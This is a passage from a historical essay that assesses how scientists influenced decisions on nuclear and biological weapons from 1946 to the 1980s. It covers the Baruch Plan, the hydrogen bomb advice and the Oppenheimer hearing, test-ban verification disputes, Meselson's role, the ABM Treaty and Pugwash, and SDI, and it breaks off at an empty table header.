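The scientists cared even more about international control. Oppenheimer was the main author of the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, named after Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, later the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. It proposed that an international authority own or manage the dangerous parts of the industry, such as uranium mines and the plants that make bomb material, rather than rely on inspectors to catch governments cheating there. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June, with punishments for violators that no country could veto. The Soviet Union refused, and the Baruch Plan had failed by the end of the year.

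Oppenheimer and his colleagues influenced the American government more than the Franck committee had. They proposed an option to officials, and the government adopted a version of it as policy, but the outcome depended on the Soviet government.

The failure has several explanations. The Federation of American Scientists' essay says that the Soviet Union wanted its own bomb before it accepted a plan that might leave the United States with a monopoly. Von Hippel and Yoshida suspect that Stalin was too paranoid for any offer to work, even if the United States had not bombed Japan. Drueding, who concentrates on the scientists' campaign, says that international control was the goal they most wanted and "least understood how to pursue", because American public support did not change foreign leaders' minds.

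These explanations are compatible, but the Soviet ones seem more important. A cleverer campaign in American newspapers could hardly have persuaded Stalin. Disagreement among scientists doesn't explain the result either, since almost all of them agreed on the Baruch Plan, as Levine notes in *Mixing Science with Politics*, a review of Gilpin's book. They had been divided over the May–Johnson bill but still defeated it, because the people they needed to persuade were American politicians who were willing to meet them.

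The movement then declined under anti-communist pressure and had more or less closed down by 1950. When the hydrogen bomb became an urgent question in the autumn of 1949, a few dozen people with security clearances argued about it in secret.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, uses an atomic bomb to fuse light atoms, mainly deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more of it makes the explosion bigger, so the only limit on the explosion's size is how large a bomb a plane or ship can carry.

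*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that most of the leading physicists changed their minds about the hydrogen bomb at least once. In June 1945, the four members of the Scientific Panel wanted to pursue it. In September, after Hiroshima, they opposed it, and Compton wrote that they would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory won through the disaster it would cause. By 1947 or 1948, with the Cold War under way, Compton and Fermi supported it again. Teller was the most consistent and wanted to build it throughout. But by his count, only three senior physicists worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for a combined total of about eleven months.

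In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, called for an intensive effort on the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb. On 10 October Lawrence and his colleague Luis Alvarez told McMahon in Washington that the Soviets might be ahead in developing one. They reasoned that the Soviet physicist Kapitza was a leading expert on light elements, and that a country that could not match America's atomic bombs had every incentive to try something else. Their argument gave officials reason to ask whether such a Soviet programme existed, but it wasn't evidence of one.

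The Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, for advice. Eight of the committee's nine members met over the last weekend of October. A week earlier, Oppenheimer had written to Conant, also a member, that "it would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". Conant was firmly against it, "on moral grounds" according to Lilienthal's diary. Lilienthal thought the committee might well have favoured the Super without Conant. Oppenheimer later credited Conant with changing his mind, and said in 1957 that it had been a mistake to go along with him. Conant's moral conviction therefore probably changed the committee's advice.

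In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) gave technical, strategic and moral reasons against developing the hydrogen bomb. On the technical side, the bomb would almost certainly need tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that had to be made in reactors, and only a full test could show whether a design worked. Yet the members thought an imaginative effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Their technical doubts therefore supported caution, but not a refusal ever to build it.

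The strategic reasons were that the Super might be no cheaper than atomic bombs per area destroyed, and that the United States already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate if the Soviet Union used a Super. The committee recommended putting more effort into battlefield atomic weapons and studying how to produce more bomb material.

In December, Lee DuBridge, a member of the committee and the president of Caltech, compared the Super with atomic bombs. The area a bomb destroys grows with its energy to the power of two-thirds, so a weapon with 1,000 times the energy destroys 1,000^(2/3) = 100 times the area. But few targets are that large, and he thought 30 atomic bombs could do the same job on any realistic target. The bomb material and reactor time needed for one Super could have produced about eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, DuBridge estimated that the Super was two or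 three times cheaper for each square mile destroyed, a much smaller advantage than the figure of 1,000 suggested.

The moral reason was that nobody could confine such a weapon to military targets. The committee wrote that using it would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb.

All eight members opposed an all-out effort, but they disagreed about whether the United States should renounce the super bomb unconditionally, and explained their views in two annexes. In the majority annex, Conant, Oppenheimer, DuBridge and three others wrote that the bomb "should never be produced", whatever the Soviets did. They hoped the United States could limit war by its example. In the minority annex, Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a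 pledge not to develop it. They thought American instruments would probably detect a test even without inspectors, and that existing atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation.

### Truman's decision

On 9 November, the atomic energy commissioners voted three to two against the Super. The civilian commission that the scientists had fought for in 1946 gave the advice most of its scientific advisers wanted, but Truman didn't take it.

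Supporters of the Super answered the moral argument. McMahon told Truman that he could see "no moral dividing line" between one big explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage. He asked what was wrong with using one bomb to burn 1,000 square miles if 143 atomic bombs could do the same. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, wrote that war itself was immoral and that it was "folly to argue whether one weapon is more immoral than another". Strauss doubted that "a government of atheists" would give up the weapon on moral grounds.

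McMahon's question was a good one to ask people who had helped build the atomic bomb and were now recommending more of them. DuBridge gave the best answer. He said nobody needed to prove that the atomic bomb was moral and the Super immoral. He argued that America should try to improve its moral position if it was already bad, and avoid making it worse if it was good. The Joint Chiefs' answer is too broad, because if no weapon is worse than any other, there was also no reason to object to Haber's gas.

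Acheson, by now Secretary of State and the adviser Truman trusted most on the matter, had a different objection. After talking to Oppenheimer, he asked how anyone could persuade a "paranoid adversary" to disarm "by example". This objection is more serious for the majority annex, which relied on example, than for Fermi and Rabi's pledge, which relied on detecting tests. As Galison and Bernstein say, the two physicists were offering a middle way.

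The pledge is easy to miss because it comes in the last paragraph of their annex, after a page on why the weapon is evil. The moral language weakened the advice by drawing attention away from its most practical proposal. Galison and Bernstein also point out that neither annex explained why the United States would ever need a weapon that was evil in any light, even if the Soviets built one first.

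A purely strategic report would probably have failed too. On 31 January 1950, a committee of Acheson, Lilienthal and the Secretary of Defense recommended going ahead with the hydrogen bomb, though Lilienthal was reluctant. Truman approved in a seven-minute meeting. Galison and Bernstein consider his decision virtually inevitable, given his own inclinations, his respect for Acheson and the pressure from Congress. In March, after the physicist Klaus Fuchs had confessed to passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, Truman secretly ordered preparations for production, before anyone knew how to make the bomb work.

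The General Advisory Committee proposed alternatives to an all-out effort, and its opponents considered its arguments closely enough to answer them point by point, but it did not change the decision. Several members blamed secrecy, because Truman had forbidden advisers to speak in public. Polls partly support their view. About 73 per cent of the public approved of building the bomb, so an open debate would probably not have led to outright renunciation. But around half wanted to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first, and by March that share had risen to 68 per cent, which suggests that Fermi and Rabi's idea might have been popular.

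Some of the committee's warnings turned out to be right. The majority had said that the weapon would damage America's reputation. In March 1954, an American test in the Pacific contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. President Eisenhower worried that the world would go on thinking "we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". The majority was less accurate about the Soviet Union, which it thought might not have a hydrogen bomb within ten years. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

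### Teller and Lawrence

Scientists also campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, and their side won. Lawrence and Alvarez lobbied McMahon and the commissioners, and Teller urged Los Alamos to make an all-out effort. Rabi later complained that they had broken the rules by going around the official advisers. Galison and Bernstein defend them, arguing that Oppenheimer lobbied too and that people without a seat on the advisory committee had to find other ways to be heard.

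It is harder to say how much the physicists changed. The congressional committee on atomic energy had raised the idea of an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb in September, before Lawrence and Alvarez arrived, and the Joint Chiefs later supported it too. The physicists probably made McMahon more confident and gave him arguments that sounded expert, but Truman would very likely have made the same decision without them.

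They were also wrong about the race. The first American hydrogen bomb that a plane could carry exploded in March 1954, twenty months before the Soviet one. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore laboratory, argued much later that the United States may have missed a chance to prevent a race. The twenty-month gap shows that the United States could have waited a while without falling behind, but not that Stalin would have kept a pledge.

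In March 1950, Teller published an appeal for physicists to return to weapons work. He wrote that it was "not the scientist's job to determine whether a hydrogen bomb should be constructed", and that the American people and their representatives should decide. But he had spent the previous autumn pressing for a decision to build it. As he had over Szilard's petition, he invoked the limits of a scientist's role when the government was already doing what he wanted.

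### "Technically sweet"

The moral argument against the hydrogen bomb had more effect on other scientists than on the government. Truman ordered work on the bomb, but he couldn't make physicists take part. In February 1950, twelve of them, including Bethe, publicly called it "a means of extermination of whole populations" and asked the United States to promise never to use it first. Bethe told Los Alamos that developing it was morally wrong and that he would not work on it unless war broke out. Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director, complained that the lack of enthusiasm among Oppenheimer, Bethe and others was making it hard to recruit.

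After the Korean War began in June 1950, Bethe and other opponents of the hydrogen bomb reluctantly agreed to act as consultants, though Bethe still hoped that the bomb would prove impossible. For a time it looked as though it might. Calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested that the deuterium would stop burning, and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission warned Congress that making the tritium for one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 or 150 ordinary atomic bombs.

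In March 1951, Ulam and Teller proposed a different design for the hydrogen bomb. Earlier designs relied on extreme heat to ignite the deuterium. The new one used radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fuel to a very high density first, which removed many of the obstacles. Bethe now joined the project in earnest. He had always said he would help if the Russians might build a hydrogen bomb first, and such a bomb was now clearly possible. The United States tested the first full device in the autumn of 1952.

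Describing the change in 1954, Oppenheimer said that when physicists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He said the same had been true of the atomic bomb. The remark is famous because Oppenheimer seemed to be admitting that the moral objections of 1949 had lasted only as long as the technical ones. Strauss had suspected something similar in 1951, complaining that people who had first opposed the Super for moral reasons were now using scientific ones.

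But the remark does not reliably describe Oppenheimer's own conduct. In 1952, a year after welcoming the new design, he sat on a State Department panel that tried to stop the first test, hoping for an agreement with the Soviet Union to ban such tests. He made the remark at a hearing where his accusers said he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb, so he had good reason to stress how readily he had accepted it. The remark better describes Los Alamos in 1945, where some scientists put off arguing about whether to use the atomic bomb until after the test.

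### The hearing

By 1954, Oppenheimer's opponents were using his advice as evidence against him. In 1952, several scientists who supported the Super had written to Truman to prevent Oppenheimer's reappointment to the General Advisory Committee. The chemist Wendell Latimer warned of his "mystic pacifist philosophy", although Oppenheimer had just been recommending more battlefield atomic weapons. Truman didn't reappoint him. In November 1953, William Borden, a former aide to McMahon, accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet spy, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb.

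All eight witnesses against Oppenheimer at his security hearing had supported the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Teller testified that he would prefer to see the country's interests in "hands which I understood better, and therefore trust more". He also claimed the United States could have had the hydrogen bomb about four years earlier with Oppenheimer's moral support in 1945. Teller had worked on the problem for years and still had no new ideas in the autumn of 1950, although more physicists might have found the right design sooner. In June 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission declared Oppenheimer a security risk, which ended his career as a government adviser.

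Moral language later let Oppenheimer's opponents treat a disagreement about weapons as a question about his character and loyalties. Such attacks didn't automatically follow from strong moral language, though. Five people who had supported the hydrogen bomb in 1949 testified for him, and a sixth, Arthur Compton, sent a letter. Other opponents of the bomb, such as Conant and Rabi, had used equally strong language and kept their clearances, but Oppenheimer also had a left-wing past that his enemies could use.

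Gilpin's 1962 book divides the scientists of this period into three schools. The control school wanted international agreements. The finite containment school accepted atomic bombs as a way to contain the Soviet Union but resisted ever larger weapons. The infinite containment school, which included Teller and Lawrence, thought an arms race was unavoidable until the political conflict ended. These labels are useful for arguments but fit people less well. Fermi, for example, changed his mind about the Super at least three times between 1945 and 1949. Galison and Bernstein blame the hearing transcripts for the idea that two fixed camps had opposed each other all along.

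Gilpin thought that political judgement would always enter into scientific advice, so governments should make scientists with opposed politics argue with each other, preferably in study groups lasting several months. The General Advisory Committee had one weekend to consider the hydrogen bomb, and neither Alvarez, who wasn't invited, nor Teller took part. If they had, the committee would have had to say what the United States should do if the Soviets built the bomb anyway, and Alvarez and Teller would have had to explain how they knew that the Soviets were ahead.

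## What scientists changed in arms control from 1957 to the 1980s

In 1958, President Eisenhower sent Ernest Lawrence, who opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and Robert Bacher, a physicist who cautiously favoured one, to Geneva in the same delegation. Gilpin later recommended a similar approach. The delegation had to work out with Soviet scientists whether a monitoring system could detect secret tests. The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed five years later.

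Scientists and their admirers claim some credit for that treaty, for the end of the American biological weapons programme in 1969, for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and for restraint over missile defence in the 1980s. These results were better than those of the advice against the hydrogen bomb, but in each case politicians also had their own reasons for doing what the scientists wanted.

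### Fallout and Pauling's petition

The American test of March 1954 that contaminated the Japanese fishing boat also dropped fallout on Rongelap, an inhabited Pacific atoll, where many children later developed thyroid tumours. The physicist von Hippel (2024) explains in *Not just Oppenheimer* that about half the radioactivity from the largest tests rose into the stratosphere and came down slowly all over the world. A survey in St Louis collected 320,000 baby teeth between 1959 and 1970 and found strontium-90, a product of nuclear explosions that the body absorbs much as it absorbs calcium. Linus Pauling in the United States and Andrei Sakharov, who designed hydrogen bombs for the Soviet Union, each warned about radioactive carbon, which they estimated would cause millions of cases of serious illness over thousands of years.

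Pauling also organised a petition by scientists against the tests. Von Hippel reports that it had 11,000 signatures in 1957, while the Ethics and Public Policy Center says that Pauling presented 9,235 to the United Nations on 15 January 1958. Both figures may be roughly right if signatures kept arriving after he presented it. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee summoned Pauling and asked whether Communists had helped with the petition.

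The petition didn't give officials a new option, because American and Soviet diplomats were already suggesting a test ban as a first step towards disarmament in 1957. The fallout research was more useful because it showed that there was strontium in children's teeth, which people couldn't have found out without scientists. They may not have needed scientists to tell them that a nuclear war would be terrible, as Lord Adrian thought.

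On 24 June 1957, Lawrence and Edward Teller met Eisenhower to argue for more tests, which they said would lead to bombs with little or no fallout. Two days later, Eisenhower told reporters to expect "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*. John Foster Dulles, his Secretary of State, had heard the same appeal and urged him not to change his position on a test ban. The promise of a clean bomb suggests that public alarm about fallout was already affecting the debate, since even supporters of testing thought they had to address it.

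### Eisenhower's science advisers

Until late 1957, most of the scientific advice that reached Eisenhower on weapons came from the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department, which both opposed a test ban. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik that October, Eisenhower brought a group of independent scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. Early in 1958, a panel that included people from all three bodies and the CIA could not agree whether stopping tests would be a net military advantage, according to its conclusions, published by the US State Department. In April, the Committee said it thought a lasting halt soon after the next American test series would be greatly to the country's technical advantage, because the United States was ahead and would stay ahead. Officials could accept this military argument even if they were not worried about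 fallout.

Eisenhower refused to begin political talks until experts from both sides had agreed on a way to monitor a nuclear test ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that experts couldn't solve political problems, but gave in. Dulles told the press that the American scientists would treat the matter as purely technical, and that he did not foresee "any need for political guidance". The physicist James Fisk, whom officials considered neutral, led the American delegation.

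The experts met in Geneva 30 times in July and August 1958. They had seismic readings from just one underground explosion, a small American test called Rainier, but they agreed that a workable system was possible. In Eisenhower (1958), *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, the president called this a most important conclusion, especially as the Soviet experts shared it. He proposed negotiations and offered to suspend American tests for a year once the talks began.

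The advisers and experts probably changed this decision. Eisenhower had made the experts' agreement a condition of negotiating, and without the Committee he would have heard mainly from scientists whose employers wanted to keep testing. But he and Dulles already leaned towards a ban, and he had chosen the advisers. Truman, who wanted the hydrogen bomb, rejected similar advice from equally distinguished physicists.

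### Two formulas for an underground explosion

The agreement began to fall apart within months. In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests, five of which produced useful seismic waves. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, Fisk told officials that the new readings were considerably more reliable than Rainier's. The new readings suggested that small explosions were harder to detect than the experts had thought. Soviet and Western scientists met again in late 1959 to argue about the data, as Barth describes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*.

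On a seismograph, a small underground explosion looks much like a small earthquake. The two delegations needed a formula for the magnitude *M* of the tremor that an explosion of *Y* kilotons would cause. From the same few tests they arrived at different ones:

- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The formulas give the same answer at about 45 kilotons. At 1 kiloton, where log *Y* is zero, the American formula gives 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. That gap matters because small earthquakes are much more common than larger ones. The Americans calculated that about 25,000 earthquakes a year would be at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion, and the Soviet scientists' final figure was 3,000. Anyone looking for a secret test would have to distinguish it from these earthquakes, so many Americans thought the monitoring system was hopeless, while the Soviet delegation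 thought it was adequate.

The difference came from decisions about which readings to trust. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko left out two Californian stations that had recorded unusually weak tremors, and all stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where he considered readings unreliable. The American statistician John Tukey replied that other statisticians would look at anyone who did this "in a very peculiar way". The delegations also argued about which seismograph was best, with no Soviet scientist defending the American instrument and no American criticising it.

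Barth found that the scientists' positions matched their nationalities completely, but he found no evidence that the American government had told its delegation to stress disagreements, or that the Soviet scientists didn't believe their own arguments. Moral and political views can influence a technical judgement without anyone lying. Suppose two scientists agreed that a system would catch half of all secret one-kiloton tests. One who mainly fears the arms race could call that adequate, because few governments would risk a scandal for one tiny test. Another who expects the Soviet government to cheat, and thinks small weapons could decide a war, would call it useless. They disagree about which mistake would be worse. These fears can also make a scientist quicker to discard a doubtful reading. Heather Douglas thinks nobody outside the laboratory can check hidden choices of this kind.

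The Americans also brought a theory that a country could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. Scientists at RAND had developed it in 1958 at Teller's suggestion. They calculated that a cavity could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, enough to hide an explosion twenty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Albert Latter, who opposed a test ban, presented the theory with Hans Bethe, who wanted one. The Soviet scientists first refused to discuss it, then argued that a cavity might make the signal stronger.

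Bethe's part in this is the dispute's best example of a moral self-image that helped. He evidently thought an adviser had to report findings that hurt his own cause. He was less reliable on politics than on physics. In August 1960 he wrote in a magazine article that the Soviet negotiators he had met were sincere and did "not intend to cheat". The Air & Space Forces Association notes in its article on the dispute that the Soviet Union broke the informal moratorium on testing about a year later. But Bethe had kept his trust in the negotiators separate from his calculations, so readers could reject his political judgment and still accept his physics.

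### The treaty of 1963

Time magazine reported that by the spring of 1960, American detection experts were unanimously telling Congress that methods of hiding small nuclear explosions were improving faster than methods of finding them. Talks on a complete test ban continued without success. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war, their leaders settled for a partial ban that still allowed underground tests.

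The Cuban missile crisis is the best rival explanation for the 1963 test ban treaty. It probably explains the treaty's date, but it doesn't explain why the treaty left out underground tests. The scientists' dispute mattered a great deal to that omission, which Barth attributes to the failure to agree on detecting small explosions. Teller's side lost the argument about atmospheric tests, but the United States could still develop weapons through underground testing, which it did until 1992.

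Pauling received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1963. His campaign and the fallout research helped make atmospheric testing unpopular, but no known document shows that they changed a decision by Kennedy or Khrushchev. The campaign may have made a complete test ban less likely. Most people objected to fallout, and underground tests produced very little of it, so public pressure to stop testing was much weaker once the tests moved underground.

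In the Soviet Union, Sakharov had tried to use his access to Khrushchev instead. In 1961 he told Khrushchev in front of other officials that most of the planned large tests were unnecessary. According to Sakharov's memoirs, Khrushchev said he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. The tests went ahead.

### Meselson and biological weapons

Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, spent the summer of 1963 working for the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and visited Fort Detrick, the army's centre for biological weapons. He asked why the United States wanted such weapons and was struck to hear that they were much cheaper than nuclear ones. He thought this was a good reason not to develop them. A rich country with nuclear weapons had little use for a cheap way of killing large numbers of people, and its research could show poorer enemies how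 to do it.

Early in 1967, Meselson and other scientists sent President Johnson a petition about chemical and biological weapons. Some 5,000 people had signed it, but it had no obvious effect. Two years later Henry Kissinger, whom Meselson knew from Harvard, became President Nixon's national security adviser, and Meselson began to send him papers. Nixon ordered a review of policy on these weapons in May 1969. On 25 November he announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and confine its research on them to defence.

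The military had long had doubts about biological weapons. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, the wind can blow them in the wrong direction, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, had asked for the review himself, and Congress was putting pressure on the army after thousands of sheep died near a nerve gas testing site in Utah in 1968. These reasons might explain the outcome without Meselson, but the programme had survived the military's doubts for years, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted to keep some of it in 1969.

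Meselson made it easier for Nixon to act on the doubts by arguing that giving up the weapons would benefit the country. His influence is a little easier to see in the decision on toxins, poisons that living things produce. It was unclear whether the November announcement covered them. Meselson argued in a paper that it should, and Nixon renounced toxins in February 1970. The State Department and the president's science advisers also wanted this, so it is impossible to say how much the paper contributed.

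Nixon's decision opened the way to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. For years Meselson found the official explanation, contaminated meat, plausible. He may have been slow to suspect that the Soviets were breaking the agreement because he had worked so hard for it. But in 1992 he led a team to the city and helped show that the anthrax had come from a military plant.

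### Missile defence in the United States

In 1967, President Johnson decided to build a system of anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. His science advisers had told him that the Soviet Union could easily get round it and would respond by building more weapons. Johnson went ahead for political reasons, because Nixon, who was preparing to run for president, was claiming that the Soviets were ahead in missile defence.

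The interceptors carried warheads about 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the Defense Department planned to station them in the suburbs of cities such as Boston, Chicago and Seattle. Nearby residents were horrified. In March 1968, Bethe and Richard Garwin, two of the government's senior advisers, explained in *Scientific American* how decoys and other tricks could confuse the system's radars.

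President Nixon moved the sites away from the cities and renamed the system Safeguard. This addressed the residents' complaint but not the physicists', since decoys would work just as well against interceptors in the countryside. Scientists critical of the system testified alongside officials at Senate hearings. In August 1969, the Senate approved the first sites only on the vice-president's casting vote. According to von Hippel, the administration then decided to use the system as a bargaining chip.

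The scientists therefore probably changed what Congress was willing to pay for, although they needed angry suburban residents to get its attention. It is less clear that they changed Nixon's mind. The Wilson Center describes him as a supporter of missile defence who was reluctant to limit Safeguard after fighting so hard for it. He also wanted an agreement with Moscow before the 1972 election. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* quotes Kissinger telling members of Congress in June 1972 that limiting defences "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems". The scientists had been making almost exactly the same argument, and Kissinger had taken part in a Harvard–MIT seminar with several of them around 1960. But he was defending a treaty he had already negotiated, and he needed the members' support.

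*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty attracted support from people with different goals. Some hoped it would lead to disarmament, some thought it would make war less likely by keeping both sides vulnerable, and others expected it to give the United States a military advantage. If so, the scientists supplied one of several good reasons for the treaty, and Nixon could support it without accepting theirs.

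### Whether Pugwash changed Soviet thinking

The treaty also needed Soviet agreement. It allowed each country to defend only two sites, later reduced to one. The American scientists argued for such limits on the grounds that if one side built a defence, the cheapest way for the other to overwhelm it would be to build more missiles. They also argued that in a crisis, a country with a defence would be tempted to strike first, because its interceptors would then have to stop only the few missiles the enemy had left.

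Many people found this hard to accept because it requires a government to leave its own citizens unprotected. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, angrily rejected the idea when Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, put it to him in June 1967, but his government signed the treaty within five years.

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives scientists much of the credit. In *Unarmed Forces*, which draws on Russian archives and interviews, he concludes that international networks of scientists at times played a crucial role in Soviet policy because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. The Pugwash conferences began as an effort to warn the world, but by the 1960s they also let American scientists explain their case against missile defence to Soviet colleagues in private. The Americans could argue that limits were in the Soviet interest, and the Soviet scientists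 had some reason to believe them after knowing them for years.

The evidence that minds changed is fairly good. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a careful test of Evangelista's case, reports that the head of the Soviet delegation seemed deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 but was more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Two Americans who met him before and after thought the meetings had persuaded him. In December 1967, Soviet officials attended a session of a smaller Soviet–American study group that had grown out of Pugwash.

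There is much less evidence about what happened next. Some Soviet scientists knew the country's leaders and could have passed the argument on, but almost no surviving records show that they did. In a 1994 conversation (Russian Peace and Democracy, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*), Evangelista said that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope.

In September 1972, Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, wrote a report crediting Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the 1963 test ban, the Biological Weapons Convention and the treaty on missile defence (Evangelista, 2023, *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*). But he had a motive to exaggerate, because he was trying to persuade the government to keep supporting the group (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019, *Article Review Forum No. 852*). His list is also suspiciously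 long. The report is therefore better evidence of how Soviet scientists wanted officials to see them than of what they had achieved.

The main rival explanation is that Soviet leaders had decided that missile defence wouldn't work. They would then have given up almost nothing by limiting it, and Leonid Brezhnev badly wanted an agreement with the United States. Evangelista himself lists the cost of the arms race and the rough equality of the two arsenals among the other reasons for restraint. Rani considers it about equally likely that the leaders had given up on the technology or were still hopeful about it. The scientists' argument would have been crucial only if they were still hopeful. The chance that Pugwash made the difference is therefore at most about a half, which is hard to reconcile with Rani's description of the treaty as a "big win" for unofficial diplomacy. One reader of her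 study made a similar objection.

Scientists would have had some influence under either explanation. If the leaders had lost faith in missile defence, they had presumably heard from engineers that the tests were going badly. The dispute is therefore partly about whether technical advisers or scientists with a mission to prevent war had more effect.

The treaty's effect on the arms race was probably small. Neither country was about to build a defence that could stop a full attack, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972. Rani thinks the treaty helped mainly by improving relations between the two governments and giving them a basis for later negotiations.

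### Star Wars and the Soviet advisers

President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) reopened the question in the 1980s. Besides the boycott, it prompted the American Physical Society to appoint a study group on the lasers and particle beams proposed for the programme. Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories led the group. Its members, some of whom worked at weapons laboratories, had access to secret research.

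Their report, published in April 1987, found that most of the crucial components would have to improve by several powers of ten. The best chemical lasers, for example, needed to become at least a hundred times more powerful. The group did not call such a defence impossible or say whether the country should want one. The Society's governing council addressed that question separately, in a statement opposing any early decision to deploy. Separating the two made the report hard to dismiss as propaganda, because readers who distrusted the council's politics could still check the laser figures.

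The report probably didn't change much by itself. The group had not studied interceptors that destroy a missile by hitting it, and the Pentagon was already planning to deploy those first. Congress kept cutting Reagan's requests, but it was also worried about the budget deficit, and the Democrats had won control of the Senate in 1986.

The Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov advised Mikhail Gorbachev on arms control. Velikhov and his colleagues argued that the Soviet Union could defeat Reagan's missile shield (SDI) with cheap countermeasures and didn't need to build its own. But Gorbachev still insisted on limits to SDI before he would agree to large cuts in missiles, and this helped wreck his summit with Reagan in October 1986. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists had told Soviet officials in April 1985 that cuts should come first. If both sides began to disarm, he said, "there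 would be no political support for Star Wars" in the United States.

The government sent Sakharov into internal exile in 1980 and released him in December 1986. At a public forum in Moscow in February 1987, he gave the same advice, saying that missile defence would never work against a strong opponent and that the Soviet Union should stop making other agreements depend on it. Two weeks later Gorbachev dropped the condition for medium-range missiles, and in December he and Reagan signed a treaty to eliminate them. Sakharov's advice was not the only reason, because some of Gorbachev's other advisers also wanted the change and the Soviet economy was in trouble. In 1961 Khrushchev had ridiculed Sakharov, even though he was then a celebrated weapons designer. Gorbachev did what he advised soon after his return from exile, mainly because Gorbachev wanted different things from Khrushchev.

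Velikhov had a clearer success with nuclear testing. Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985, but the Reagan administration refused to join him. That October, Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that an outside group could come and verify the halt. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, took up the idea, and by July 1986 American seismologists had set up a station near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Soviet refusal to accept enough inspections had helped to block a complete test ban in the 1960s, but the government now allowed foreign private citizens to keep instruments in the country.

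Velikhov and his American partners gave Gorbachev an option he would probably not otherwise have had. According to von Hippel, their project also encouraged Congress to press for a test ban, and in 1992 Congress imposed a moratorium on American tests. Von Hippel was one of the project's organisers, so he may overrate its effect. The Soviet Union had collapsed by 1992, which gave Congress another good reason to stop testing.

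### Advisers and campaigners

The scientists with the easiest access were often those who saw themselves as protectors. Teller and Lawrence could offer Eisenhower a cleaner bomb, while Pauling could only ask him to stop testing. Scientists who seemed neutral also gained access, and Fisk led the Geneva delegation largely because he belonged to neither camp. Those who felt a duty to warn had to rely more on the public, but several also had access. Bethe sat on Eisenhower's advisory committee while he argued for a test ban, and Meselson had organised a petition before he wrote for Kissinger. In their private advice, they usually appealed to the national interest, whatever their moral reasons.

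Advising the government limited what scientists could do independently. In the early 1960s, the State Department barred scientists who advised the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from holding separate meetings with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. Advisers who spoke out publicly could also annoy the president. In 1973 Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee, some of whose members had openly opposed missile defence and his plans for a supersonic airliner. Lord Adrian had feared that officials would stop trusting advisers who campaigned, and this happened under Nixon.

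*The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (von Hippel, 2025) draws the lesson that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists if the public is engaged. The American argument over missile defence strongly supports this. The advisers failed to stop the system through private advice in 1967, and the suburban protesters alone would probably have been satisfied when Nixon moved the interceptors, but together they nearly stopped it. Public alarm also gave politicians a reason to want a test ban treaty, and advisers worked out which tests it could cover.

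But the rule doesn't hold everywhere. Meselson had some help from public anger about chemical weapons, but there was no mass movement against germ warfare. Soviet scientists had almost no public to appeal to before the late 1980s. Evangelista thinks that respect for science gave them privileged access to their leaders, while American scientists had to compete with many other groups. Soviet scientists' access was enough when the leader was looking for a way to do what they suggested, but otherwise they had nobody else to turn to, as Sakharov found in 1961.

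| Case | Channel | Grade of influence | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
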